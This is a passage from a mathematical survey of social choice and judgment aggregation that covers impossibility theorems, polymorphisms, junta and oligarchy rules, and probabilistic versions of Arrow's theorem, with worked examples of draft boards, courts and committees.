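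| Members 1 and 2 | army | army | army | navy | air force |
| Members 3 and 4 | army | army | army | air force | navy |
| Member 5 | army | navy | navy | air force | air force |
| Member 6 | navy | army | navy | air force | air force |
| Member 7 | navy | navy | army | air force | air force |

If *y* and *z* change places, members 1 and 2 merely trade classifications with members 3 and 4, so *y* and *z* must go to the same service. If any two of *v*, *w* and *x* change places, two of the last three members trade classifications, so *v*, *w* and *x* must also go to the same service. The board can therefore fill at most two services, and no rule exists, even though 7 is a prime number greater than 5.

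### Several categories for one object

Fioravanti and colleagues avoid these obstacles by letting the group put an object into several categories. Each individual still chooses one category per object, while the group must choose at least one. Neither the individuals nor the group may leave a category empty. For instance, if some residents of a city classify a greening project under biodiversity and others under climate, the city can list it under both.

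One approach keeps independence but replaces unanimity with supportiveness. Unanimity alone would allow a rule that follows two residents when they agree about a project but lists it under every heading when they disagree, including headings that nobody proposed.

One rule that meets these conditions puts each object in every category that anyone proposes for it. It treats individuals, objects and categories equally, however many there are of each. If half the residents put one project under arts and another under climate, and the other half do the reverse, the rule puts both projects under both headings.

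A further condition, responsibility, requires that whenever the group puts an object into a category, at least one person who put it there has a classification that guarantees this result, whatever the others submit. The remaining rules are junta rules, which fix a set of people, the junta, for each object and category. The group puts the object into the category exactly when at least one member of the junta does.

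The juntas for any one object must all share a member. Otherwise, each person could put the object in a category whose junta they do not belong to, and the object would have no category. The juntas for any one category must also all share a member, or the category could be empty.

The only remaining rule that satisfies anonymity is the one that accepts every proposal. A single resident can therefore add a heading to any project, and a large city may list most projects under most headings. A quota of two supporters would prevent this, but a project on which no two residents agree would have no heading.

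Each member of an oligarchy can block a decision, whereas any member of a junta can secure one. If the group may give each object only one category, every junta consists of the same single person, the dictator in Maniquet and Mongin's theorem.

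## The algebraic characterisation and the removal of unanimity, 2015 to 2026

Most of the proofs so far rely on analysing winning coalitions in a group of any size. Researchers later used algebraic methods to show that, in most cases, the rules for two or three people are enough to determine whether a feasible set forces a dictator.

The link to algebra is the concept of a polymorphism. A polymorphism of a set *X* consists of one function for each issue, and together these functions turn any rows taken from *X* into another row of *X*. In an example from Szegedy and Xu, a jury must decide whether the suspect had a knife and whether the suspect was the murderer. The jury agrees that the murderer must have had a knife, so (0,1) is infeasible. The function "and" gives a yes when everybody says yes:

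| | Had a knife | Was the murderer |
|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Juror 2 | 1 | 0 |
| "And" | 1 | 0 |

Each function uses only its own column, as independence requires, and the last row is always feasible. A polymorphism is therefore the same thing as an independent aggregator. Algebraists call unanimity "idempotence", supportiveness "conservativity" and a dictatorship a "projection". Filmus credits Szegedy and Xu with first making the connection explicit, although Rubinstein and Fishburn had already used the idea in 1986.

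### Constraint satisfaction

Computer scientists had studied polymorphisms because of constraint satisfaction problems, such as drawing up a timetable. These problems require giving each variable a value so that certain groups of variables take only permitted combinations. A polymorphism that respects every constraint turns several solutions into another, and the available polymorphisms indicate how hard the problem is.

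Adding any three solutions to a system of parity requirements gives another solution, and eliminating variables solves the system quickly. By contrast, when the points of a network must be coloured with three colours so that linked points differ, dictatorships are the only unanimous functions that always turn correct colourings into a correct colouring. This colouring problem is NP-hard, which means that a quick method for it would yield quick methods for a vast range of other problems.

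To tell easy problems from hard ones, researchers needed to know which functions can be polymorphisms. For yes-or-no positions, the logician Emil Post had largely answered this question decades earlier. Nesting rules for a feasible set, with the results of some used as the votes in another, produces another rule for that set. Post's classification implies that if a collection of unanimous functions is closed under nesting and contains anything besides dictatorships, it contains "and", "or", three-person majority or three-person parity.

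### A new proof for yes-or-no issues

Szegedy and Xu used this classification to prove Dokow and Holzman's theorem in a new way. On a totally blocked set, the same function must decide every issue, so either all rules are dictatorships or one of the four functions works on every issue.

Only parity can work on a totally blocked set. Suppose that "or" works and that some minimal infeasible combination contains two yes answers. If one person answers no to the first of these issues, another answers no to the second, and both otherwise agree with the combination, then "or" gives the whole combination, which is infeasible. So each minimal infeasible combination contains at most one yes. Then no arrow in the entailment graph leads from a yes to a no, and the set is not totally blocked. The same argument with yes and no exchanged excludes "and". Majority works only on median sets, which are never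 totally blocked. Parity works exactly on affine sets.

Szegedy and Xu use constructions known as gadgets to derive new requirements from *X*, in order to show that one function decides every issue. In the cyclic coding of three alternatives, the infeasible patterns are all yes and all no. If the second answer is no, the first and third cannot both be no, and if it is yes, they cannot both be yes. First and third answers that meet both requirements must therefore differ.

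A unanimous rule for rankings must respect this derived requirement too. If every voter answers the first and third questions differently, the group must also answer them differently, and the same holds for the other pairs of questions. Going from the first question to the second reverses every vote and the group's decision, and going from the second to the third reverses them back, so the group must decide the first and third questions by the same function. This is another form of the first step in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

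Szegedy and Xu adapted a 1968 theorem by D. Geiger to show that this method always works. A feasible set *X* is an impossibility domain exactly when one can derive every possible requirement by combining copies of *X*, fixing some answers and leaving others open. One can therefore prove that dictatorship is unavoidable with a few well-chosen gadgets, without considering the possible rules one by one.

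### The ways to avoid a dictator

If a set is not totally blocked, different functions may decide different issues. Szegedy and Xu show that for each issue, either every independent and unanimous rule leaves the decision to one person, or some rule decides it by one of Post's four functions. In the earlier example, where three of a firm's four applicants are siblings, one person must decide about all three, but the firm can decide about the outsider by "or".

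Kirousis and colleagues give a simpler test for the whole set. A set of yes-or-no evaluations allows a rule without a dictator exactly when the set is affine or allows such a rule for two people. The two-person rule decides each issue by "and", by "or", or by following one of the two people.

This test needs no separate case for majority voting, because any median set also has a two-person rule. On each issue, the rule takes the majority of the two people's evaluations and a fixed feasible evaluation, the default. This amounts to "and" on issues where the default is no and "or" where it is yes. For example, two examiners could take the median of their grades and a fixed grade of 5. Grades of 3 and 9 would give 5, and grades of 7 and 9 would give 7.

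Most of these rules have already appeared in examples:

| Rule | Feasible set that allows it |
|---|---|
| Parity among three people | *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" |
| Majority among three people | Grades, with one issue for each minimum mark |
| "And" on every issue | *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*"; partitions |
| "Or" on every issue | Hiring at least three of five applicants |
| "And" on some issues, "or" on others | The cabinet's claims about emissions and the conditional that connects them |
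| A different person for each part | Two unrelated posts, each with three candidates |

Filmus's 2026 restatement of the result omits the last row and lists only parity, majority, and rules that use "and" or "or" on every issue. The firm with two unrelated posts is a counterexample to this restatement, because its only rules without an overall dictator give each post its own dictator.

### Three or more positions

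When some issue has more than two positions, there are far more possible rules, but small groups are still enough to test for a dictator. Szegedy and Xu proved that, under supportiveness, a set that allows a rule without a dictator for a group of some size also allows one for three people. Kirousis and colleagues showed that if such a set allows none for two people, it allows at least one of two kinds of rule for three. When exactly two of the three people agree on an issue, the first kind always adopts their position and the second always adopts the third person's.

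Suppose a clinic must fill a morning, an afternoon and a night shift, and permits only four rotas:

| | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota 1 | Ann | Bob | Carla |
| Rota 2 | Bob | Carla | Ann |
| Rota 3 | Carla | Ann | Bob |
| Rota 4 | Ann | Ann | Ann |

Three managers can decide each shift by majority, or give it to Ann if they propose three different people. If at least two managers submit the same rota, the clinic adopts it. If all three submit different rotas, Ann works every shift. Both results are feasible, and the clinic only gives a shift to someone a manager proposed for it.

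With two managers, any rule that satisfies supportiveness makes one of them a dictator. For example, if one submits rota 1 and the other rota 2, the clinic cannot mix the rotas, so whoever prevails on the morning shift also prevails on the other two shifts. Comparisons between the other rotas link all such choices, so the same manager prevails in each.

This reasoning is the core of Kirousis and colleagues' theorem that a set is totally blocked exactly when every supportive rule for two people makes one of them a dictator. If paths connect all choices, whoever prevails in one prevails in all. If they do not, the two people can use a rule like the one Dokow and Holzman constructed for yes-or-no issues, with person 1 prevailing in some choices and person 2 in the others.

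If the clinic requires only unanimity, two managers are enough. They can give a shift to Ann whenever they disagree about it, even if neither of them proposed her. Any two different rotas then lead to rota 4.

In general, testing a set under unanimity may require more than three people. Szegedy and Xu prove that when there are at least three positions, it is enough to examine groups with at most as many people as there are positions. Suppose there are four positions and the smallest group that can avoid a dictator has five members. On any issue, two of the five must agree. Treating these two as one person gives a rule for four people, which must be a dictatorship because five was the smallest number. The result on that issue is therefore a position that somebody holds. This is true of every issue and every profile, so the five-person rule is supportive. But if a supportive rule without a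 dictator exists, there is also one for three people, so five cannot be the smallest number.

With only two positions, groups of two would not be enough, because a parity rule for the judges who consider *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" requires three people.

### Stricter tests than the absence of a dictator

Szegedy and Xu propose a stricter test than the usual one. A parity rule and a rule that gives two posts separate dictators both pass the usual test but fail theirs. For every person and every issue, the others must be able to vote in some way that makes this person's vote irrelevant. The same must hold when everyone votes within a smaller set of positions, provided the rule's results always stay in that set. Majority voting among three people passes because two people who agree can outvote the third. A parity rule fails because any member of its group can always reverse the result.

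Kirousis and colleagues instead require that nobody dictate the choice between any two positions on any issue. They show that a supportive rule of this kind exists exactly when three people can use one with a limited form of anonymity. When two of them agree and the third differs, the result must not depend on which of them differs. Parity rules meet this condition, but rules that give each issue its own dictator do not.

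This second test also determines how hard certain constraint satisfaction problems are to solve. In these problems, each variable belongs to one issue, and each constraint either has the form of *X* or limits a single variable to certain values. If *X* passes the test, there is a fast method for solving all of these problems. If *X* fails, the problems are NP-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

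### The cost of checking a feasible set

Szegedy and Xu's theorems reduce the search for a rule without a dictator to a finite number of candidates, but that number can be very large. Suppose a draft board assigns four conscripts to three services. Three members can make 27 combinations of proposals about each conscript, or 108 for all four. The board can respond to each combination in three ways, so there are 3¹⁰⁸ candidate rules, more than 10⁵¹.

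In *On the Computational Complexity of Non-dictatorial Aggregation* (2017), Kirousis, Kolaitis and Livieratos found a much faster method for supportive rules. It compares every two evaluations in *X*. For any two issues on which they differ, it checks whether *X* contains a mixture of them that takes its position on the first issue from the first evaluation and on the second issue from the second evaluation. If there is no such mixture, a person who submits the first evaluation and prevails on the first issue must also prevail on the second. The draft board has 36 feasible classifications, so there are 630 pairs to compare.

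If chains of these links do not connect all choices, they can be used to construct a two-person rule without a dictator. If the chains do connect all choices, existing algorithms can check for the two kinds of three-person rule. The whole procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of *X*. For yes-or-no issues, an algorithm that is allowed to guess needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of that size.

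However, *X* may be very large. Ten alternatives have 3,628,800 strict rankings, although a fairly short formula can describe them all. Kirousis and colleagues show that when the input is a formula instead of a list of evaluations, the question is at least as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. The same holds when the input is an agenda of logical propositions. Neither version can have a quick general method unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly.

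An algorithm is useful for the groups Kirousis and colleagues have in mind, which repeatedly decide on new sets of issues with different constraints. For a single problem, such as the aggregation of rankings, one proof is enough.

### Fixed answers in place of unanimity

Unanimity excludes rules that ignore everybody, but it also excludes some less extreme rules. Elchanan Mossel determined all the independent rules for rankings. For three alternatives, they are:

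- Dictatorships.
- Inverse dictatorships, which turn one person's ranking upside down.
- Rules under which the group always answers yes to one of the three cyclic questions and no to another.

For example, a group can always rank *a* over *b* and *c* over *b*. Alternative *b* is then last, and the group can decide between *a* and *c* by majority vote. Filmus calls such a set of fixed answers a certificate, because it guarantees a feasible result whatever the group decides on the other issues.

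In 2025 Filmus extended this result to other feasible sets, given a choice of which relabellings of positions to allow, such as reversing every answer. Filmus proved that if every independent rule for two people is either a certificate or a dictatorship up to an allowed relabelling, the same is true for any number of people. The theorem requires that every position occur in some feasible evaluation and that, for each issue, some feasible evaluation can be made infeasible by changing only the answer to that issue.

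If the allowed relabellings never merge two positions into one, it is usually enough to examine rules for one person. The exceptions are sets for which at least one of the following holds:

- One can change the position on some issue to a certain fixed position in any feasible evaluation, and the evaluation stays feasible.
- Two people can use a rule without a dictator that decides each yes-or-no issue by "and" or "or" and leaves any other issue to the first person.
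- Two people can use a rule under which each of them can bring about any position on any issue, whatever position the other takes.

With yes-or-no issues, the last exception arises only for affine sets. A court of two judges considering *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*" can accept a proposition exactly when the judges agree about it. If one holds (1,0,0) and the other (0,1,0), they agree only about the third proposition, so the result is (0,0,1), which is consistent. The court accepts *p* when both judges reject it, which violates unanimity. Without the unanimity requirement, affine sets can therefore be detected with two people instead of three.

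The theorem gives a short proof of Mossel's result for three alternatives. A rule for one person can fix, copy or reverse each answer. Fixing the first answer as yes and copying the other two turns (0,1,1) into the cycle (1,1,1), and so does reversing only the first answer. Checking the other combinations the same way leaves only rules that copy every answer, reverse every answer, or fix two answers in opposite ways.

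None of the exceptions applies to the six rankings. Changing an answer to a fixed position can produce a cycle, as the example of (0,1,1) showed. If a two-person rule uses "and" on the first two questions and either "and" or "or" on the third, the rankings (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) give "no" on all three questions. The other combinations fail for similar reasons. The set of six rankings is also not affine. Certificates, dictatorships and inverse dictatorships are therefore the only possibilities for any number of voters.

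With four or more alternatives, there are also mixed rules, such as always putting *d* last and letting one person rank the other three. This rule is not a dictatorship, because that person does not control where *d* goes. It is not a certificate either, because the fixed answers about *d* do not by themselves guarantee a ranking. Filmus leaves open how to extend the theorem to mixed rules.

### All rules for symmetric feasible sets

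When feasibility depends only on the number of yes answers, Filmus determines every independent rule. This goes further than the earlier classification, which showed only when a group can avoid a dictator. For *m* issues, apart from the trivial case in which everything is feasible, the rules are:

| Permitted number of yes answers | All independent rules |
|---|---|
| One out of two | Any rule for the first issue; the second issue gets a yes exactly when the first would get a no if everyone reversed their vote |
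| None or all | Any rule, if it is the same for every issue |
| Any even number, or any odd number, with *m* at least 3 | The parity of a fixed group's votes, with the answers reversed on a suitable selection of issues |
| At most *w*, with *m* at least 3 | Any rules for which coalitions that win a yes on *w* + 1 different issues always share a member |
| At most *w*, or all, with *w* between 1 and *m* − 2 | The same oligarchy on every issue, a yes on every issue regardless of the votes, or a permanent no on at least *m* − *w* issues |
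| Any other requirement | Dictatorships, certificates and, if reversing every answer always preserves feasibility, inverse dictatorships |

Exchanging yes and no gives the corresponding rules for "at least" requirements.

A club that may admit at most one of three applicants can decide on each by majority vote, because any two majorities share a member and no member may vote for two applicants. But if a club must admit exactly two of four applicants, it has only three kinds of independent rule. It can follow one member, admit the two applicants whom one member rejects, or admit the same two however the members vote.

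Filmus also published a formalisation of the main results in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### All rules for surjective classifications

In 2026, Filmus used these results to find every independent rule for classifications that leave no category empty. If there are at least two categories and at least as many objects as categories, but not exactly two of each, only two kinds of rule exist. Either one person determines the whole classification, up to a renaming of the categories, or every category has some object that the group always puts in it. For example, a board assigning five conscripts can send the first to the army, the second to the navy and the third to the air force whatever the votes, and decide on the other two by plurality vote.

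Citizen sovereignty excludes the rules with permanent assignments, which leaves the renamed dictatorships that Cailloux and colleagues found.

With three or more categories, it is enough to examine rules for one person, because no single assignment guarantees that every category is filled. For three conscripts and three services, one can write such a rule as a table. Each row belongs to a conscript, each column to the service that the person proposes, and the entry is the service that the board chooses:

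| | Army proposed | Navy proposed | Air force proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscript *x* | navy | air force | army |
| Conscript *y* | navy | air force | army |
| Conscript *z* | navy | air force | army |

A feasible proposal selects one entry from each row and each column, and the three entries must name different services. Two entries that name the same service must share a row or a column, since otherwise some proposal would select both. Three non-overlapping proposals can cover all nine entries, so each service appears exactly three times. Its three entries must therefore fill a row or a column.

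A full row and a full column always cross, so either every service fills a column or every service fills a row. In the table above, each service fills a column, and the rule renames the services in the same way for every conscript. If each service fills a row, every conscript has a permanent assignment.

The case of more objects than categories is harder, and Filmus proved it with the help of ChatGPT. Suppose there are *m* objects and *n* categories, and no object has a permanent assignment. For the army never to be empty, there must be *k* proposed categories and a set of at least *m* − *k* + 1 objects such that the group sends an object in the set to the army whenever the person proposes one of the *k* categories for it. Every feasible proposal puts at least *k* objects into these categories. At most *k* − 1 objects lie outside the set, so the army receives at least one object.

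The army takes up at least *k*(*m* − *k* + 1) entries in the table, which is never less than *m*. The same is true of every other category. Since the table has only *mn* entries, each category must take up exactly *m*. This forces *k* to be 1 for every category, and the rule then renames the categories in the same way for all objects. A similar count shows that permanent assignments cannot cover some categories but not others.

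### All rules for partitions

For partitions of three or more items, requiring unanimity leaves only oligarchies. Filmus shows that without unanimity, the group can divide the items into fixed blocks and always separate items from different blocks. Each block of three or more items either has its own oligarchy or always stays together. For a block of two items, the group can use any method, such as majority voting, to decide whether to join them.

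The result for symmetric sets explains why. With three items, the number of pairs that receive a yes answer can be zero, one or three. By the table of rules for symmetric sets, the same oligarchy decides all three pairs, or the group always joins all three items, or it always separates at least two of the pairs.

If the group sometimes joins *a* with *b* and sometimes joins *b* with *c*, it must use the same rule for all three pairs, so it also sometimes joins *a* with *c*. Items that the group sometimes joins therefore form blocks, and overlapping sets of three extend the same rule across each block.

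Suppose a museum sorts its collection into classes and always separates plants from minerals:

| Block | How the museum decides whether two items belong together |
|---|---|
| Plants | All botanists must agree to join them. |
| Minerals | All geologists must agree to join them. |
| Two old coins | The whole staff decides by majority vote. |

The result is always a partition, and the botanists' views on minerals have no effect. Under unanimity, the museum could not divide the work this way, because the same people would have to decide about every pair. The drawback is that the museum would keep a fossil plant apart from the minerals even if all its staff wanted to group them together.

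## Rules allowed to give an infeasible result with small probability

The theorems so far exclude any rule that gives an infeasible result for even one profile, but a committee might well accept a rule that fails once in a million votes. With three alternatives and 30 voters there are about 2 × 10²³ profiles, and Arrow's theorem guarantees only that at least one of them produces a cycle.

How often a rule fails depends on how likely each profile is. In the usual model, individuals draw their evaluations independently from the same distribution. The simplest choice makes all feasible evaluations equally likely. Nehama (2010), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, calls this choice "certainly unrealistic" but useful for proving lower bounds on the probability of failure. A weaker bound then holds for any distribution that gives each profile at least a fixed fraction of its uniform probability.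 No such bound can hold for all distributions, because one can always pick a distribution under which only profiles with a feasible result occur.

### Rankings

With three voters and three alternatives, majority voting produces a cycle on 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%. According to *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020), Georges-Théodule Guilbaud calculated in 1952 that the probability of a cycle approaches about 8.8% as the number of voters grows.

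In 2002 Gil Kalai proved that other rules can produce cycles much less often only by coming close to a dictatorship. His theorem covers balanced, independent rules for three alternatives, where "balanced" means that each alternative beats each of the others with probability exactly 1/2. If such a rule produces a cycle with probability δ, it differs from some dictatorship or inverse dictatorship on at most a share *K*δ of profiles, where the constant *K* does not depend on the number of voters.

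The reason is easiest to see if the group uses the same function for all three cyclic questions. Count a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and let *A*, *B* and *C* be the group's answers. The sum *AB* + *BC* + *CA* is 3 if the answers form a cycle and −1 otherwise. Writing E for the average over all profiles, this gives

P(cycle) = (1 + E[*AB*] + E[*BC*] + E[*CA*]) / 4.

For a single voter, each of these averages is −1/3, because any two of the questions have the same answer in only two of the six rankings. The three averages add up to −1, so the probability of a cycle is zero, as it must be under a dictator.

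Kalai's method splits the group's function into parts that depend on one voter, parts that depend on two voters jointly, and so on. The weights of the parts add up to 1, and a part that involves *k* voters contributes its weight times (−1/3)ᵏ to each average. If the single-voter parts have total weight *w*, the other parts can lower each average by at most (1 − *w*)/27, so a cycle has probability at least 2(1 − *w*)/9. Cycles can therefore be rare only if *w* is close to 1. Ehud Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor proved that a balanced yes-or-no function with *w* close to 1 almost always gives one particular voter's answer, or almost always gives the opposite. For majority voting in a large group, *w* is about 0.64, so the probability of a cycle is at least 8%, not far below Guilbaud's figure.

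### Why nearly constant rules need a separate condition

Without balance, a group can avoid most cycles by favouring one alternative. Suppose it puts *a* over *b* unless everybody prefers *b*, puts *a* over *c* unless everybody prefers *c*, and chooses between *b* and *c* by majority. This rule is independent and unanimous and has no dictator. It can produce a cycle only if all voters rank *b* over *a* or all rank *c* over *a*. With 21 voters and equally likely rankings, the probability of that is less than one in a million. But *a* nearly always comes first, so the voters have almost no influence over its position.

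*A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel, 2009) replaced balance with a condition that excludes only such rules. Let ε be any number greater than zero, and consider an independent rule for three alternatives. If the rule has probability at least ε of ranking each alternative above each other one, and probability at least ε of differing from each dictatorship and inverse dictatorship, then it produces a cycle with probability at least δ. Here δ is greater than zero and may depend on ε, but not on the number of voters. Mossel also proved a version for more alternatives.

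The central step concerns two voters who influence different questions. A voter's influence on a question is the probability that changing their answer changes the group's answer. Suppose Ann has noticeable influence on the first cyclic question and Bob on the second. Mossel shows that, with a probability that does not shrink as the group grows, the other votes let Ann decide the first question and Bob the second, provided each gives a suitable answer to the other's question.

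Suppose Ann gives that suitable answer to the second question and the opposite answer to the third. Her answers then form a ranking whatever she says about the first question. Suppose Bob gives his suitable answer to the first question and the opposite answer to the third. The group's answer to the third question is now fixed. Ann can choose her answer to the first question so that the group's answer to it matches the group's answer to the third, and Bob can do the same with the second question, which completes a cycle. There are only 36 possible pairs of rankings for Ann and Bob, so they submit such a pair with probability at least 1/36.

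If no two voters have influence of this kind, then either one voter has all the noticeable influence or no voter has much influence on more than one question. In the first case, the rule is close to a dictatorship or produces cycles. In the second, cycles have a fixed minimum probability unless the rule is nearly constant on some questions.

Mossel's δ equals exp(−*C*/ε²¹) for some constant *C*, which is extremely small. For ε = 0.1, the exponent is −*C* × 10²¹. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved δ to a constant times ε³ and showed that this is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. In an example of the kind Keller uses, the group always answers no to the first cyclic question. It answers yes to each of the others unless an unusually large majority says no, which happens on 1% of profiles. A cycle occurs only when the group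 answers no to both of these questions. Since voters tend to answer the two differently, this happens on only about one profile in a million, the cube of 1%. Yet on about 1% of profiles, the rule differs from the nearest rule that never produces a cycle. Filmus describes the relation between δ and ε in Mossel's theorem as linear, which is true only for balanced rules.

### The court

For the court's propositions *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*", majority voting gives an infeasible result more often than it does for rankings. If the four feasible evaluations are equally likely, the majority judgments of three judges are inconsistent on 6 of 64 profiles, or 9.4%. As the court grows, the probability approaches 25%. In a large court, each premise has a majority about half the time, independently of the other, so both have one about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the judges accept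 both premises, so liability almost never has a majority.

Nehama asked whether another rule could do better, and relaxed independence as well as feasibility. The rule may give infeasible results on a share δ of profiles, and it may differ from an independent rule on a share δ. For the court, Nehama proved that such a rule must be within ε of an oligarchy or almost always reject one of the premises, provided that δ is less than *C*ε⁴/*n*², where *n* is the number of judges. With a hundred times as many judges, this bound on δ is ten thousand times smaller, so the theorem left open whether a very large group could have an attractive rule that rarely fails.

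There was no such gap for affine sets. If the propositions are *p*, *q* and "*p* if and only if *q*", a rule that breaks each condition on a small share δ of profiles is within 27δ of a rule that always satisfies both, whatever the number of judges. This extends a 1990 result from computer science, in which Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that one can test whether a function is a parity of some of its inputs by checking a few random sums.

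*AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues, 2019) shows that if a court of any size decides all three propositions by the same function and its judgements are almost always consistent, the function is close to an oligarchy or a constant.

They also show that tolerating just one kind of inconsistency does not help. Suppose a monotone rule rarely finds the defendant liable without accepting both premises. When it accepts both, it finds the defendant liable with a positive probability *q* that is about the same for all typical votes on the contract. Then the rule must still be close to an oligarchy or a constant, and *q* must be close to 1.

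*Approximate Polymorphisms* (Chase, Filmus and colleagues, 2021) shows that even if the court's judgements need only be consistent with probability above about 0.815, its function must lean towards one answer or a few judges must have a noticeable effect on it. A large court that accepts about half of all premises and gives no judge much influence will therefore contradict itself at least about 18.5% of the time.

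### How a rule can recognise the issue

Chase and colleagues extended the theorem about the court to every case in which logically unrelated premises determine a conclusion. If the group uses the same function for all issues and almost never contradicts itself, the function is close to one that never leads to a contradiction, or to a constant, a dictatorship or an inverse dictatorship. There are exceptions when the conclusion is that the premises are not all true, or that none of them is true.

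Suppose a large group considers *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*". The only functions that always give a consistent result when applied to all three propositions are dictatorships. Now consider this function:

| Share of the group that says yes | The group says yes if |
|---|---|
| At most 60% | Ann and Bob both say yes |
| More than 60% | Ann or Bob says yes |

If all consistent evaluations are equally likely, about 50% of voters accept each premise and about 75% accept "not both". The group applies the same function to every issue, but the number of yes votes almost always shows whether the issue is a premise or the conclusion. The function can therefore combine Ann's and Bob's votes with "and" for the premises and "or" for the conclusion. The group then accepts "not both" exactly when Ann or Bob rejects a premise. Because the group also rejects a premise in exactly those cases, its judgements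 are consistent.

The rule is still close to one that never fails, which uses "and" for the premises and "or" for the conclusion on every profile. For this reason, Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, allow a different function for each issue and prove the general theorem for yes-or-no issues. The theorem covers any feasible set and any distribution that gives every feasible evaluation a positive probability. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, which does not depend on the number of individuals, such that any independent rule that fails with probability at most δ is within ε, on each issue, of an independent rule that never fails.

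The exact lists of rules therefore also describe what is possible when a group tolerates rare infeasible results. For example, a club that must admit exactly two of four applicants gains no essentially new rule by allowing a small chance of admitting more or fewer.

### Flexible sets

Alekseev and Filmus prove the same theorem for issues with more than two positions, provided the feasible set is flexible. A set is flexible if, for every issue, it contains an evaluation that stays feasible when its position on that issue is changed to any other.

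A draft board with four conscripts and three services has a flexible set. Any three conscripts can fill all the services, so the fourth can go anywhere. With only three conscripts, the set is not flexible, because moving any one of them leaves a service empty.

Because of flexibility, a random profile can be drawn in two stages. The first stage settles most individuals' evaluations completely but leaves some individuals with one open issue each, on which any position is feasible. In the second stage, these individuals fill in their open positions independently. Different people fill in different issues, so the group's positions on different issues are now independent. If the group takes each of several positions with probability at least η, it takes all of them with probability at least ηᵐ, where *m* is the number of issues. An infeasible combination of such positions would therefore occur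 more often than the allowed probability δ. Every combination of likely positions must then be feasible, so replacing the unlikely positions with likely ones gives a rule that never gives an infeasible result.

This argument requires that the first stage rarely settle the group's position by itself, so Alekseev and Filmus first fix the votes of a limited number of influential individuals. Yes-or-no sets need not be flexible, and the proof for them handles parity requirements separately.

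Alekseev and Filmus conjecture that the theorem holds without assuming flexibility. The simplest case they cannot settle has three issues, each with positions 0, 1 and 2, and an evaluation is feasible when the sum of its positions is not divisible by 3. For any two positions, exactly one choice for the remaining issue is infeasible, so no evaluation is flexible on any issue.

They also conjecture that δ can be a power of ε, or even a constant times ε. In their general proof, 1/δ is a tower of repeated exponentials that grows taller as ε shrinks, so the theorem gives no usable bound for a real committee. For affine sets given by a single parity requirement on at least three issues, they prove that a constant times ε is enough under any distribution that gives every feasible evaluation a positive probability. Keller's example rules out such a linear relation for rankings.

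### Classifications

In May 2026 Filmus applied this theorem to classifications that leave no category empty. The order in which one chooses the quantities is important:

1. Fix the number of objects and categories, with at least two categories, at least as many objects as categories, and not exactly two of each. Also fix a distribution that gives every permitted classification a positive probability and does not change when one renames the categories.
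2. Choose any sufficiently small ε.
3. The theorem then supplies a δ.
4. This δ works for any number of individuals and any independent rule.

If the rule leaves a category empty with probability at most δ, and assigns no object to any single category with probability 1 − ε or more, then some dictatorship, possibly with the categories renamed, agrees with the rule on each object with probability at least 1 − ε.

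If δ could depend on the number of individuals, the theorem would add nothing to the exact one. Four conscripts and three services allow 36 classifications, so if these are equally likely, each profile of a ten-member board has probability 1/36¹⁰. A rule whose probability of failure is smaller than this never fails. Because δ is the same for all boards, failures cannot become arbitrarily rare as the board grows unless the rule also comes close to a dictatorship or a constant.

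Requiring unanimity does not exclude rules that are almost constant. In Filmus's example, the group follows a unanimous vote on an object and otherwise puts it into a fixed category, with the fixed categories chosen so that none is left empty. Suppose a board of ten normally sends *w* to the army, *x* to the navy, and *y* and *z* to the air force. The probability that all ten members agree on a given conscript is 1/3⁹, so the board departs from its fixed list on fewer than one in 4,900 profiles. With 20 members, the figure is less than one in 290 million. This rule is independent, unanimous and anonymous, and it almost never leaves a service empty, but the votes rarely affect the result.

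The nearest rule that never gives an infeasible result is the fixed list, which is not unanimous. Filmus therefore first had to find all the independent rules for classifications, including those that violate unanimity.

When there are as many objects as categories, the set is not flexible, so Filmus gives a separate proof. For three conscripts and three services, the proof shows that each conscript's probability of going to a given service must be close to 0, 1 or 1/3. Either the board almost always produces the same list, or all these probabilities are close to 1/3 and one member decides almost everything. Here δ can be a constant times ε⁴, far larger than the general theorem provides.

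### Partitions

The version for partitions leads to oligarchies. Assume there are at least three items and a probability distribution that gives every partition a positive probability and stays the same when the items are renamed. If the group's answers almost always form a partition, and there is no pair of items that the group almost always separates, then its decisions on all pairs are close to those of a single fixed oligarchy.

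This also limits the size of the oligarchy. With three items and five equally likely partitions, each person joins a given pair with probability 2/5. An oligarchy joins a pair only when all its members do, so one with three members would join it 6.4% of the time. So if a museum's rule joins each pair on at least a tenth of profiles and gives an infeasible result rarely enough, it is close to an oligarchy with at most two members, however many people work there.

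### Rare violations of independence

*Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach* (Falik and Friedgut, 2012) requires the result to be feasible on every profile and allows rare violations of independence instead. It studies rankings but treats each alternative's place as an issue, so independence means that an alternative's place in the group's ranking depends only on the places the voters give it. This is the same problem as filling jobs when there are as many candidates as jobs.

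A violation occurs when a voter changes their ranking but keeps some alternative in the same place, and that alternative's place in the group's ranking changes. Falik and Friedgut add up the probabilities of violations over all voters and alternatives. If the total is at most ε and there are *m* ≥ 3 alternatives, the rule is within a constant times *m*⁸ε of a constant rule or of a dictatorship, possibly with the places renamed.

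The number of voters does not appear in the bound, but it affects the total. If each of 1,000 voters causes a violation with probability 0.001, the total is already 1 and the theorem gives no information. The theorem therefore excludes rules that almost never violate independence, but not rules under which every voter occasionally causes a small violation.

### What the random model leaves out

All these results for independent voters assume that every feasible evaluation has a positive probability. They do not apply, for example, if voters' preferences are always single-peaked, because some rankings then never occur.

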